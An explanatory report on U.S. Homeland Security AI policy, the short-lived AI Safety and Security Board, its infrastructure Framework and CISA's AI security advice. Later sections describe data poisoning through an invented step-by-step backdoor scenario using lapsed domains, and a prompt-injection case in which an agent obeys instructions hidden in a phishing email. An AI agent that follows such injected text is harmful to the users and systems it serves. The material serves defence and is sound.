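# U.S. Department of Homeland Security AI policy and its AI Safety and Security Board

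## How did the Department of Homeland Security come to have an AI policy?

The U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the cabinet department responsible for border control, immigration enforcement, transport security, disaster relief and the defence of civilian government networks. Congress created it in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Component agencies with their own names and budgets do most of its work. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staffs the ports of entry and patrols the border. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the country and, through its Homeland Security Investigations branch, investigates smuggling and other cross-border crime. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air travellers, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responds to disasters, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services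 (USCIS) decides applications for asylum, residence and citizenship. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps government bodies and companies defend vital systems.

DHS has two roles in AI. It advises the operators of critical infrastructure, the 16 sectors such as energy, water, finance and communications whose failure would harm national security, the economy or public health. It is also a large user of AI. GovWin's market analysis *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* (2025) lists sums from the department's budget for fiscal year 2026. CBP had $137 million for the national rollout of a scanning platform that gives AI models access to inspection data, the Coast Guard had $39 million for research into AI detection technologies, and ICE had $1.4 million to add AI to a translation app for its agents. Under governance, the analysis lists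 $180,000 for one AI specialist in the science directorate's testing work.

### From a task force to an executive order

Alejandro Mayorkas, Secretary of Homeland Security under President Biden, started the policy work in the spring of 2023. In March he asked the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a body of outside advisers, for recommendations on an AI strategy. The council formed two subcommittees, one on how DHS could use AI in its missions and one on how it should defend against adversaries who use AI. In April, in his State of Homeland Security address, Mayorkas announced an internal AI Task Force. According to HSToday, its co-chairs were Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, and Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology.

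The Task Force's main job was to get AI into use. Its early projects included improving cargo screening and detecting imported goods made with forced labour. The department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties led a Responsible Use Group that assessed the risks of Task Force projects and oversaw the protection of individual rights in them. Hysen told a Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that both hostile use of AI and biased use by the department were real risks, and that "we are still early in our work".

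In September 2023 DHS announced that Mayorkas had made Hysen its first Chief AI Officer, to promote AI innovation and safety within the department and advise its leadership. Hysen remained chief information officer, so the person in charge of the department's technology was also responsible for its safe use of AI. On the same day DHS issued its first two AI policies, one on AI in general and one on face recognition. The general policy was a stopgap that set up a working group of six senior officials, including the heads of privacy and civil rights, and called for a formal directive within 12 months. DHS took 16 months to issue that directive, number 139-08.

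President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, at the end of October 2023. It required every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer, which GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* describes as the first such mandate. DHS had appointed one the month before. The order also gave DHS duties well beyond its own offices, and Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board* lists the main ones. Mayorkas was to set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure (the AI Safety and Security Board), protect U.S. networks and infrastructure, promote AI safety standards abroad, and reduce the risk that someone would use AI to create weapons of mass destruction. He was also to combat the theft of AI-related intellectual property and help the country attract and keep skilled people, which involves DHS because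 it runs the immigration system.

Six months later, DHS (2024) reported that it had named the Board's members, published safety guidelines for infrastructure operators and sent the President a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction. CISA had also finished a pilot of AI systems that help find and fix vulnerabilities in government software.

### The study of AI and weapons of mass destruction

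Biden had asked for an assessment of which AI models might add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and for recommendations. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the 24-page report. MeriTalk noted that the office finished it in late April 2024 but that it did not become public until 21 June. According to CDO Magazine, its contributors came from DHS, the Department of Energy, private AI labs, universities and outside firms that evaluate models. The report concentrated on chemical and biological agents, although its title lists all four hazards.

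Its central finding, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), was that publicly available AI tools could make it easier for a malicious person to learn how to design, make and deliver a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person would still need a laboratory, which the office considered a remaining but weakening obstacle. "Cloud labs", facilities where customers run experiments remotely, might let someone produce components of a weapon, perhaps without giving a real name. The office warned that weak spots in U.S. biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, "could increase the likelihood of both intentional and unintentional dangerous research outcomes". But it also saw beneficial uses for AI in disease surveillance, diagnostics and the detection of threats.

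The office recommended guidance on keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of the public material that developers use to train large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and stricter credentials for access to high-risk scientific databases. It asked for standards on what counts as an "unacceptably dangerous" answer from such a model. It also sought federal guidance on releasing biological design tools and large models specialised in biology or chemistry, with separate treatment of source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It called for more oversight of remote-controlled labs. It recommended that developers test their own systems by attacking them and give legal safe harbour to outsiders who report flaws.

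The recommendations were not binding. A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would explore how to carry them out through existing federal coordination groups and "associated efforts led by the White House". A new president took office seven months after publication.

### The roadmap and its three pilots

Separately from the weapons study, DHS published a roadmap in March 2024 for its own use of AI. The department said it was the first that any agency had issued after Biden's order. In it, DHS undertook to "lead across the federal government in the responsible use of AI", Federal News Network reported. Its concrete part was three pilots of generative AI, which produces text or images on request.

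Homeland Security Investigations was to use open-source language models to summarise investigative reports and search them faster. MeriTalk reported that the department thought this might help investigators spot fentanyl smuggling, child sexual exploitation, and patterns across many cases. FEMA's pilot used a language model to help local governments draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will reduce the damage from future disasters. A community without such a plan cannot get money from FEMA's mitigation programme, so help with drafting could matter most to places with few planners. USCIS used the model to help train refugee, asylum and international operations officers to interview applicants.

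By the end of October 2024, DHS had declared all three pilots "successfully tested", but the results reported in FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* were more modest and included no figures for hours saved or mistakes made. USCIS officers had reviewed the training tool favourably, and the agency would continue to assess it. Investigators would "continue to test and optimize" open-source models. FEMA had learned that it should help people understand AI and hear from the communities concerned before adding generative AI to any existing process. FedScoop took this to mean that FEMA was still at a preliminary stage, which seems right.

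The department made a larger claim in January 2025, in a playbook for federal, state and local officials who wanted to adopt generative AI. FedScoop's *DHS reveals new artificial intelligence playbook* called the playbook "a victory lap" for Mayorkas, who was about to leave office. In the playbook, DHS credited the investigators' search tool with helping to detect fentanyl networks and advance child exploitation cases. That may well be true, but the claim is the department's own, and it is hard to test without knowing what investigators would have found with the old search function.

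DHS (2025) presented the playbook as seven steps drawn from its experience:

- pick uses that serve the organisation's mission
- win over senior leaders and set up governance
- make use of the tools and infrastructure already in place
- use AI responsibly and safely
- measure progress
- train staff and hire technical talent
- ask users for feedback

Some of the advice was practical. Officials learned that certain AI systems were expensive through existing cloud contracts, that models with downloadable weights might be cheaper, and that police work might need models that can run in a secure environment. DHS (2025) also told readers to validate their metrics and monitor results throughout a pilot. This is good advice, but the department's announcements about its own pilots lacked figures of that kind.

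### The AI Corps and chatbots for staff

Mayorkas also wanted people who could build such systems. In February 2024 he began recruiting 50 AI specialists for an "AI Corps", which would work on areas ranging from fentanyl to immigration services. More than 4,000 people had applied by late April. DHS (2024) announced the first ten hires on 25 June, but the department had filled only 31 of the 50 positions by the end of October.

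The department built an internal chatbot, DHSChat, for everyone else. In January 2025, about 19,000 headquarters employees and selected pilot users in ten operating agencies could use it, according to CDO Magazine's *6 AI Uses Prohibited for Homeland Security Employees* (2025). Most of the department's staff, including border agents and airport screeners, work in those agencies, so the first release mainly reached headquarters.

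Commercial chatbots raise a separate concern because whatever an employee types into the public version of one leaves the government's systems. DHS issued Policy Statement 139-07 on commercial generative AI tools in October 2023, and later published "acceptable use" training to go with it. The training implies that staff could use some of these tools under conditions. By the spring of 2025, however, the department was blocking ChatGPT for its employees.

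The best-known exception to that block involved Madhu Gottumukkala, who joined CISA, the department's cyber agency, in May 2025 and became its acting director. Soon after arriving, he asked CISA's information office for special access to ChatGPT, according to Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. That summer he uploaded government contracting documents to the public version. The uploads set off automatic security alerts, and senior DHS officials opened a review into whether he had exposed government information. Politico reported the story on 27 January 2026, citing four unnamed DHS officials. The files were not classified, but *CISA Acting Director's ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* (Pandagle, 2026) reports that they were marked "for office use only".

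CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT and that his use was "short-term and limited". DHS also confirmed the temporary permission. This left unclear whether the permission covered these documents. In a letter of 5 February, Charles Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala why he had needed the public version, what guidance he had received, which files he had uploaded and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them. He also requested an unredacted copy of the review and set a deadline of 19 February.

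### What changed after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the duties Biden had given DHS. The same day, DHS ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the new AI Safety and Security Board and the older council whose subcommittees had worked on AI strategy.

Much of the internal structure for managing AI survived. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* says that Trump's budget office kept the chief AI officers and the AI use case inventories, the public lists of AI uses that agencies must publish. A budget office memorandum of April 2025 now required agencies to have a chief AI officer and provided for a council of these officers from across the government. The playbook also lasted at least for a while, and GovWin still counted it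 among the department's AI efforts in August 2025. It is less clear what became of the AI Corps. GovWin mentioned its recruiting drive as something DHS had already done and did not say how many specialists had stayed.

The department's AI leadership changed more than its AI rules did. By the spring of 2025, David Larrimore, the department's chief technology officer since August 2021, had succeeded Hysen as Chief AI Officer. Nextgov's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure* (2025) gives 25 April as Larrimore's last day. Antoine McCord, whose career had included the defence company Anduril, the Marine Corps and the intelligence community, had become chief information officer in March. He reorganised the technology office and, according to Wilkinson's *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* (2026), expanded the department's use of AI and its spending on biometrics.

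McCord's departure became public in August 2026. Kyle Schutt replaced him as acting chief information officer, according to *Kyle Schutt to Serve as Acting DHS Chief Information Officer* (Jamison, 2026). Schutt came from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting operation launched in 2025. *DHS picks new CIO with deep DOGE roots* (Wilkinson, 2026) cited ProPublica's reporting that he had been partly responsible for closing DHS's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which had led the Responsible Use Group in 2023.

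As of November 2026, the Secretary is Markwayne Mullin. In a letter to him that month, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained of the department's "repeated refusal to cooperate" with their oversight requests and demanded that it preserve its records. It is less clear who the current Chief AI Officer is. Hysen was both Chief AI Officer and chief information officer, so Schutt may also hold both posts, but the reports of his appointment mention only the information job. The Chief AI Officer's post has gained power. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that the officer can waive any requirement in the department's revised AI directive.

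## What was the AI Safety and Security Board, and what did it achieve?

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was a group of company heads, public officials, researchers and civil rights leaders who advised the Secretary of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure. President Biden had asked for it in Executive Order 14110. DHS announced the members on 26 April 2024, and they first met ten days later. Their main product was a voluntary guide, the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure". DHS published it in November 2024, just over two months before the Board lost all its members.

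### An advisory body that could meet in private

The Department of Homeland Security's founding notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), defined the Board's duties as "solely advisory in nature". The Board could give the Secretary information, advice and recommendations, but it could not make rules or inspect companies. It could have up to 35 members besides the Secretary, who chaired it without a vote and picked the vice chair. The Secretary appointed members to two-year terms and could dismiss them at any time.

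Secretary Mayorkas also exempted the Board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law on how federal agencies take advice from outsiders. The Act normally requires committees to announce meetings in advance, hold them in public, keep detailed minutes and let people read the papers they work from. An agency can close a meeting for certain reasons, such as national security, but must justify doing so. The Act also requires members' viewpoints to be fairly balanced.

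The Homeland Security Act allows the Secretary to set these rules aside, and Mayorkas cited the "sensitive nature of the subject matter". This was a reasonable justification, since a pipeline company is unlikely to describe its weak points in public. DHS also promised in the notice that the membership would be balanced. But without public meetings or minutes, outsiders could not see which member had argued for what, and several members ran companies with large financial stakes in AI policy.

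Under the notice, all members were also "Representative Members," and none could serve as a special government employee, an outside expert to whom federal conflict-of-interest and financial disclosure rules apply. Those rules do not cover representatives, who join a committee to speak for an outside interest. The Board was therefore designed on the assumption that its members had interests of their own.

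### The members and their critics

The department's press release, which appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), listed 22 initial members. They are grouped below by main employer.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| AI model developers (4) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet, Google's parent), Satya Nadella (Microsoft) |
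| Chips, cloud, networks and software (6) | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe) |
| Other companies (3) | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
| Government (3) | Arati Prabhakar (White House science adviser), Wes Moore (Governor of Maryland), Bruce Harrell (Mayor of Seattle) |
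| Civil rights, research and policy (6) | Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) |

Company heads held 13 of the 22 seats, and ten of those 13 ran technology companies. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru wrote that "foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement". Goldman (2024), in *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI*, quoted her alongside Mayorkas's answer to the same worry. He had told the Wall Street Journal that the executives understood the Board's mission and that it was not "about business development". Goldman accepted that a board on AI in infrastructure needs the companies that will supply the AI. That seems right, because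 Mayorkas could hardly have produced usable advice for AI developers without consulting any.

A narrower complaint concerned open models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. Goldman found no significant representative of that approach on the Board. Meta, which released its Llama models this way, had no seat ("We were snubbed", wrote its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun), and neither did Elon Musk's xAI or the open-model companies Hugging Face and Databricks. In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, the security researcher Joseph Thacker argued that companies selling closed models have a reason to advise against open ones "for 'safety reasons'", because they gain if the government comes to regard open models as unsafe. Thacker was otherwise hopeful about the Board, and thought it could help developers and infrastructure companies share what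 they knew.

Mayorkas explained leaving out social media companies, including Meta and Musk's X, by calling social media "a discrete line of endeavor" outside the centre of the Board's work, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*. That explains leaving out Facebook, since social media is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but it doesn't address Meta's Llama models, which an electricity company could download and run.

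The critics said less about the shortage of infrastructure operators. The 13 company heads included those of Delta, an airline, and Occidental, an oil producer, but none ran an electric or water utility, a bank or a hospital. Harrell came closest, because Seattle owns its power and water utilities. SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board* reported that Mayorkas chose Harrell and Moore because he thought they were "already ahead of the curve" on AI.

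The civil rights members saw industry's large presence on the Board as a reason to take part. Wiley said any board with this mission needed a civil rights perspective, because infrastructure determines whether people have equal access to information, goods and services. She also warned that it could spread bias and hate speech. Mayorkas adopted at least the language of this argument. The day after the first meeting, he said members had described civil rights as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’ of AI*.

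### From the April guidelines to the Framework

The Board could start from safety and security guidelines that DHS published for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure in the same week as the founding notice. CISA director Jen Easterly said in Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* that her agency led that work. The guidelines sorted the dangers into three categories, which DHS later reused in the Framework.

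*Attacks using AI* are attacks on infrastructure in which AI helps the attacker. DHS had already warned in its threat assessment for 2024 that AI tools could make cyberattacks on pipelines and railways larger, faster and harder to detect.

*Attacks on AI systems* target the AI that an operator relies on. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists several kinds from the guidelines. An attacker can tamper with a model's data or algorithm, craft an input that the model will misread (evasion), or knock the service offline. An attacker can also try to recover the private data a model was trained on (model inversion) or copy the model itself (extraction).

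*Failures of design or implementation* can happen without an attacker. Examples include poor maintenance, supply chain flaws, statistical bias, and staff who trust a system too much or too little. Another example is brittleness, where a system works well until conditions differ from what its designers expected.

DHS organized its advice on these risks under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) from an existing guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to the security company Duo, DHS told operators to find out where they depended on AI vendors and to divide the work of reducing risk with them. A small utility would struggle to do that alone, because it has little bargaining power and may not know what to ask for. The Framework in effect offered a ready-made division of the work.

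The Board first met on 6 May 2024. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* reports that members named problems including the lack of common approaches to deploying AI, flaws in physical security, and companies' reluctance to share information with others in their industry. Mayorkas came away thinking the Board could help align different countries' rules. DHS planned further meetings every quarter. Because of the exemption, it did not have to publish minutes, and the steps between May and the finished text are hard to reconstruct.

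DHS published the Framework on 14 November 2024, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The Board had 23 members by then, and Mayorkas said they all supported the Framework. He told reporters that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the drafting and had helped to keep the guidance practical, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

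### How the Framework works

The three categories from April describe how something goes wrong. In the Framework, DHS and the Board added a scale for how much damage follows, so that organisations could decide what to deal with first. The fullest account of it comes from the law firm Baker McKenzie, which describes four levels:

- **Asset-level risk** is disruption or physical damage at one operator, such as a design flaw that interrupts service to a local population.
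- **Sector risk** reaches beyond a single operator to the workings of a whole sector. Examples are failures of AI systems in energy or water utilities, interruptions to medical or financial services, and AI-assisted attacks on election infrastructure.
- **Systemic and cross-sector risk** spreads from one sector to others because they depend on each other. A cyberattack on information technology companies could do this, and so could an AI failure that disrupts supply chains. DHS also put large financial losses and the environmental effects of AI's growth here.
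- **Nationally significant risk** covers widespread harm to safety or rights, and AI that gives significant help to someone making or using weapons, whether conventional, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

DHS then divided the work among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society (including universities and unions), and the public sector. It sorted the recommendations into five areas of responsibility: securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying safely, and monitoring performance and impact. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, called it the first AI framework specific to U.S. critical infrastructure. NIST's earlier guide was written for all kinds of organisations and did not divide responsibilities among companies in the supply chain.

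Suppose a town's water utility buys an AI tool that controls its pumps and decides how much chlorine to add. A software company developed the tool and runs it on a cloud provider's servers. The example is invented, but the duties below come from Baker McKenzie's summary of the Framework.

The first area is *securing environments*. The cloud provider vets the suppliers of its hardware and software, controls who can log in and guards its buildings. The developer limits access to the model and its data, and writes a plan for responding to a security breach. The utility secures its existing computers, which may be old in a waterworks.

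*Design* comes next. The developer builds in security from the start, which CISA calls "secure by design", and checks the tool against what the Framework calls "human-centric values". The cloud provider reports any vulnerabilities it finds. The utility has the most to do at this stage because it is deciding what to buy. It should work out whether AI is suitable for chlorine dosing at all, follow responsible purchasing guidelines, and install safety mechanisms and human oversight. These could be a fixed upper limit on the dose and an operator who can overrule the tool.

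Under *data governance*, the cloud provider keeps the utility's data confidential and available. The developer is responsible for privacy and for the quality of the data and outputs, and the utility protects any customer records it uses to adapt the tool to the town.

For *safe deployment*, the cloud provider tests its systems. The developer confirms that the tool suits this use, explains its limits and provides a way to report flaws. The utility trains its staff and tells customers that AI helps run their water supply.

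Once the tool is running, all three have monitoring duties. The cloud provider watches for unusual activity on its servers, and the developer watches for unusual behaviour in the model. The utility tests the tool regularly and after any incident, shares data on its performance, and keeps a backup in case it fails.

If a chlorine sensor slowly loses accuracy and the tool starts adding too much chlorine, that is a failure of design or implementation, and it is an asset-level risk as long as it affects one town. If an intruder had falsified the sensor's readings, the damage could be the same, but the category would be an attack on an AI system. If hundreds of utilities had bought the same flawed tool, the failure would become a sector risk, and the developer would probably be the first to see the pattern. This is a good argument for giving duties to each company in the chain. The Framework is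 voluntary, so it cannot settle who pays when all three miss the problem. That would depend on their contracts and the courts.

The remaining two groups have broader tasks. Civil society organisations are to help write standards, do research and inform the public. Governments are to support safe adoption, advance standards through law, and use AI responsibly themselves. Federal News Network quoted the Framework's line that public bodies "should not fund discriminatory technologies", so the civil rights members' concerns reached the final text.

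The industry's influence may also show in DHS's request that developers label AI-generated content "where technically feasible and commercially reasonable", in the wording Morrison Foerster gives. A company could use the second condition to justify almost any failure to label. There is less support for Thacker's fear about open models. The closest item in Baker McKenzie's list is a "risk-based approach" to managing access to models, which does not single out open ones.

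### Did anyone adopt it?

Mayorkas told reporters that he expected the Board's members to apply the guidelines in their own organisations and persuade others to do the same. But companies were free to ignore the Framework and did not have to disclose whether they followed it. The European Union, by contrast, included legal obligations for AI in critical infrastructure in its AI Act.

The public evidence is mostly praise. In *DHS*, an article on the website of his company, IBM, Krishna called the Framework "a powerful tool" for guiding responsible deployment. Amodei was more measured, saying that it rightly stressed evaluating what models can do, testing their security and building secure internal systems. He had said in April that Anthropic advocated safety testing for the most advanced models, so his company favoured such testing before the Board existed. WaterISAC, which shares security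 information among American water utilities, sent the Framework to its members with a list of the operators' five areas, so the guidance reached the kind of organisation that needed it.

None of these shows a company changing a product, a contract or a control room because of the Framework. Such a case would be hard to identify anyway, because much of the list was ordinary good practice. Large cloud providers, for example, controlled access and guarded their data centres long before 2024. The parts most likely to change behaviour were the utility's duties when buying and overseeing AI, but few Board members could set an example there.

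The law firm Baker McKenzie thought the Framework was more likely than the Board to outlast the change of government, because industry had helped to write it. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, thought its recommendations might become an industry standard. But DHS had intended the Framework as a living document. Mayorkas wanted to adapt it to individual sectors and discuss it with other countries, and that work required DHS leaders who wanted to continue it.

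### How the Board ended

At the launch of the Framework, Mayorkas said of the Board, "I certainly hope it persists", but said he could not speak for the incoming administration. Trump had promised to repeal the executive order that called for the Board.

On 20 January 2025 the acting Secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended "all current memberships on advisory committees within DHS, effective immediately". His memo, quoted in Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025), gave eliminating wasted resources and focusing on national security as the reasons, and contained no specific criticism of the Board. Huffman did not abolish the committees themselves, and he referred to "future committee activities". Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) listed the Board among the committees that had lost all their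 members. The Board formally existed for another six and a half weeks without members.

Gary Peters (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, objected to the dismissals in a letter of 29 January to the new Secretary, Kristi Noem. He called them "brash and shortsighted" and urged her to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified replacements. His main example was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. He mentioned the AI board only in an attached table of 35 committees.

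That table also shows how weak the Board's position was. Congress had created many of the other committees by law. Peters listed the AI board as created by the president under Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked nine days earlier. Noem could still have kept it, because Mayorkas had also relied on the Secretary's general power to set up advisory committees.

She closed it instead. On 19 February Trump signed Executive Order 14217, on reducing the federal bureaucracy, in which he told his advisers to find more advisory committees to cut. DHS then ended eight bodies, including the Board, effective 7 March 2025. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) is dated 10 March and appeared in the Federal Register on 13 March, six days after the Board had formally ceased to exist. DHS explained only that ending these bodies was in its best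 interest. It also cited the Federal Advisory Committee Act as part of its authority, although Mayorkas had exempted the Board from that law.

DHS named no successor in the notice and did not give the Board's task to another office. The White House set up its own AI task force in 2026, more than a year later. Within DHS, the natural substitute would have been the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where agencies and infrastructure companies had long planned together, but Noem abolished it in the same notice.

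## What has CISA told companies about securing AI, and can it still help them?

Since 2023 CISA has based its AI advice on the claim that AI is software and its makers should secure it like any other software. It has applied that claim, with partner agencies abroad, to training data, industrial controls and AI agents. The advice is mostly sound. But CISA has lost almost a third of its staff since January 2025, and a small utility that needs help following the advice can't easily buy that help elsewhere.

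### AI as ordinary software

In August 2023, CISA officials Lai and Spring wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is "a type of software system" and must be *secure by design*. A company that follows this principle treats its customers' security as a core business requirement from the first design until it retires the product. Customers can use the product safely with little extra configuration or cost.

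Lai and Spring wanted AI makers to give flaws in their products public identification numbers, as other software companies do. They also wanted makers to list models and training data in the "bill of materials" that records what a product contains, and to guard against code that attackers hide in model files.

Their best argument is that someone who wants a model to give wrong answers could either craft an input that fools it or break into a badly protected server that runs it, and attackers already know how to break into servers. Lai and Spring therefore thought that weaknesses specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

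CISA later applied the same reasoning to *AI red teaming*, in which outsiders probe an AI system to find out how it fails. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, argued in November 2024 that this work belongs within the testing that software engineers have done for more than four decades. It argued that other software shares three traits that supposedly set AI apart. Ordinary code can also hurt people, as it did in 1986, when a timing error in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. A car's automatic brakes must also cope with unexpected situations. Ordinary software can also be unpredictable. In 2021, a tiny change in the data sent to NGINX, a popular web server, could give an attacker total control of the machine.

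The first two answers are convincing, but the third is weaker. Spring and Bawa support it with Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. The theorem limits what testers can prove, but it doesn't make programs random, and such a method can fail even on a fully predictable program. NGINX's engineers could also find and correct the faulty code, whereas there is usually no faulty line to correct when a language model gives a dangerous answer. Its developer has to retrain it or add a filter, then test again without knowing whether a slightly different question would produce the same answer.

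*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red teaming more broadly, as a critical-thinking exercise that also covers a company's governance and the assumptions behind a design. On that view, some red teaming is not part of product testing.

Two kinds of attack are the hardest to reconcile with CISA's claim. *Data poisoning* corrupts the examples that a model learns from, so the fault enters before there is a product to test. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in the material that a model reads. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA co-wrote, gives the example of an attacker who puts instructions in a phishing email. An AI agent that monitors the inbox then follows them and downloads malware. Programmers long ago dealt with a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as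 text, and developers have no equally reliable way to separate them.

### From makers to users

CISA published its Roadmap for AI, a plan for the agency's own work, in November 2023. Its stated aims were to promote the use of AI in cybersecurity, protect AI systems from attack, and deter people from using AI against critical infrastructure.

Later that month CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) released guidelines for developing AI securely. According to CISA (2023), 23 organisations from 18 countries backed the guidelines, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the U.S. signals intelligence service. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors.

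NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* is mainly for companies that provide AI products, including products built on someone else's model. The agencies asked them to treat imported models as untrusted code, limit the actions an AI component can trigger, and be able to restore a known good version after an attack. They also asked providers to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain because, they said, users typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks themselves. If a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell its users what they are accepting.

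After that, the agencies wrote more for the organisations that buy AI. In April 2024 the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, CISA and other partners issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which CISA describes as guidance for organisations running AI systems that someone else developed. The paper tells these organisations to secure the computers a model runs on, check the model before use and monitor its behaviour. This was practical, since a hospital can't wait for its suppliers to improve, but it gave more of the work to the users whose expertise the agencies had doubted five months earlier.

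CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook followed in January 2025, the same month as the separate DHS playbook on generative AI. The CISA playbook explains how AI providers, developers and adopters can voluntarily share information about threats with CISA and its partners. That information is useful only if CISA has people to read it and warn others.

### How poisoned data gets in, and how to stop it

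In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. Models learn how to make decisions from data, so someone who can change the data can alter those decisions. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) sets out ten practices, including encryption, access controls and secure deletion. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and infrastructure operators.

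The agencies warned users not to assume that datasets collected from the web are clean. Suppose an electricity company is training a camera system to spot intruders at its substations. The example is invented, but the defences come from the guidance. The attack has four steps:

1. The company starts with a public dataset, which is a list of millions of web addresses with a label for the picture at each one.
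2. Some of those websites have closed. The attacker buys their lapsed domain names and puts new pictures at the old addresses. At the addresses labelled "empty yard", the pictures now show people in a particular orange jacket.
3. The company downloads the pictures and trains its model, which learns to treat the jacket as a sign of an empty yard.
4. The system passes its tests because no test picture includes the jacket. Months later, an intruder wears one.

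The company should choose an authoritative source and record where each item came from. It can then use cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. If the people who compiled the dataset published a hash for each original picture, the company can defeat the switch in step 2 by computing its own hash for each downloaded picture and discarding any whose hash doesn't match.

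Hashes don't help if a picture was already bad when the compilers collected it, so the company should also look for abnormal material before taking the data in and refuse to store anything suspicious. It then signs the approved dataset digitally and keeps it in a database that lets staff add entries but not overwrite old ones, so an insider who tampered with the data would leave a trace. Anyone who crops or resizes a picture saves the result as a new, documented entry.

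Many companies buy a finished model and never see its training data. The agencies advised them to consider requiring a formal certification that the model is free from *known* compromised data. That guarantee is weak because the most successful poisoning goes unnoticed. Digital signatures are similarly limited, because they can show that a file is unchanged but not that its contents are true.

Hashes, signatures and logs are all older than modern AI, so this case mostly supports CISA's claim. The exception is inspecting the data itself, which matters most when the data was bad from the start and can't be done by hand for millions of pictures.

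### Industrial controls and AI agents

In December 2025 CISA, Australia's cyber agency and other partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control pumps, turbines and other machinery. The agencies told operators to understand the risks, consider whether a task needs AI, keep humans overseeing it, and have a safe way to continue if the AI fails.

In May 2026, six agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published the guidance on AI agents, which can plan and act without continuous human involvement. The guidance is for government, infrastructure operators and industry. CISA (2026) highlighted limits on access, strong identity management and continuous monitoring. In the full text, the agencies are blunter, advising organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

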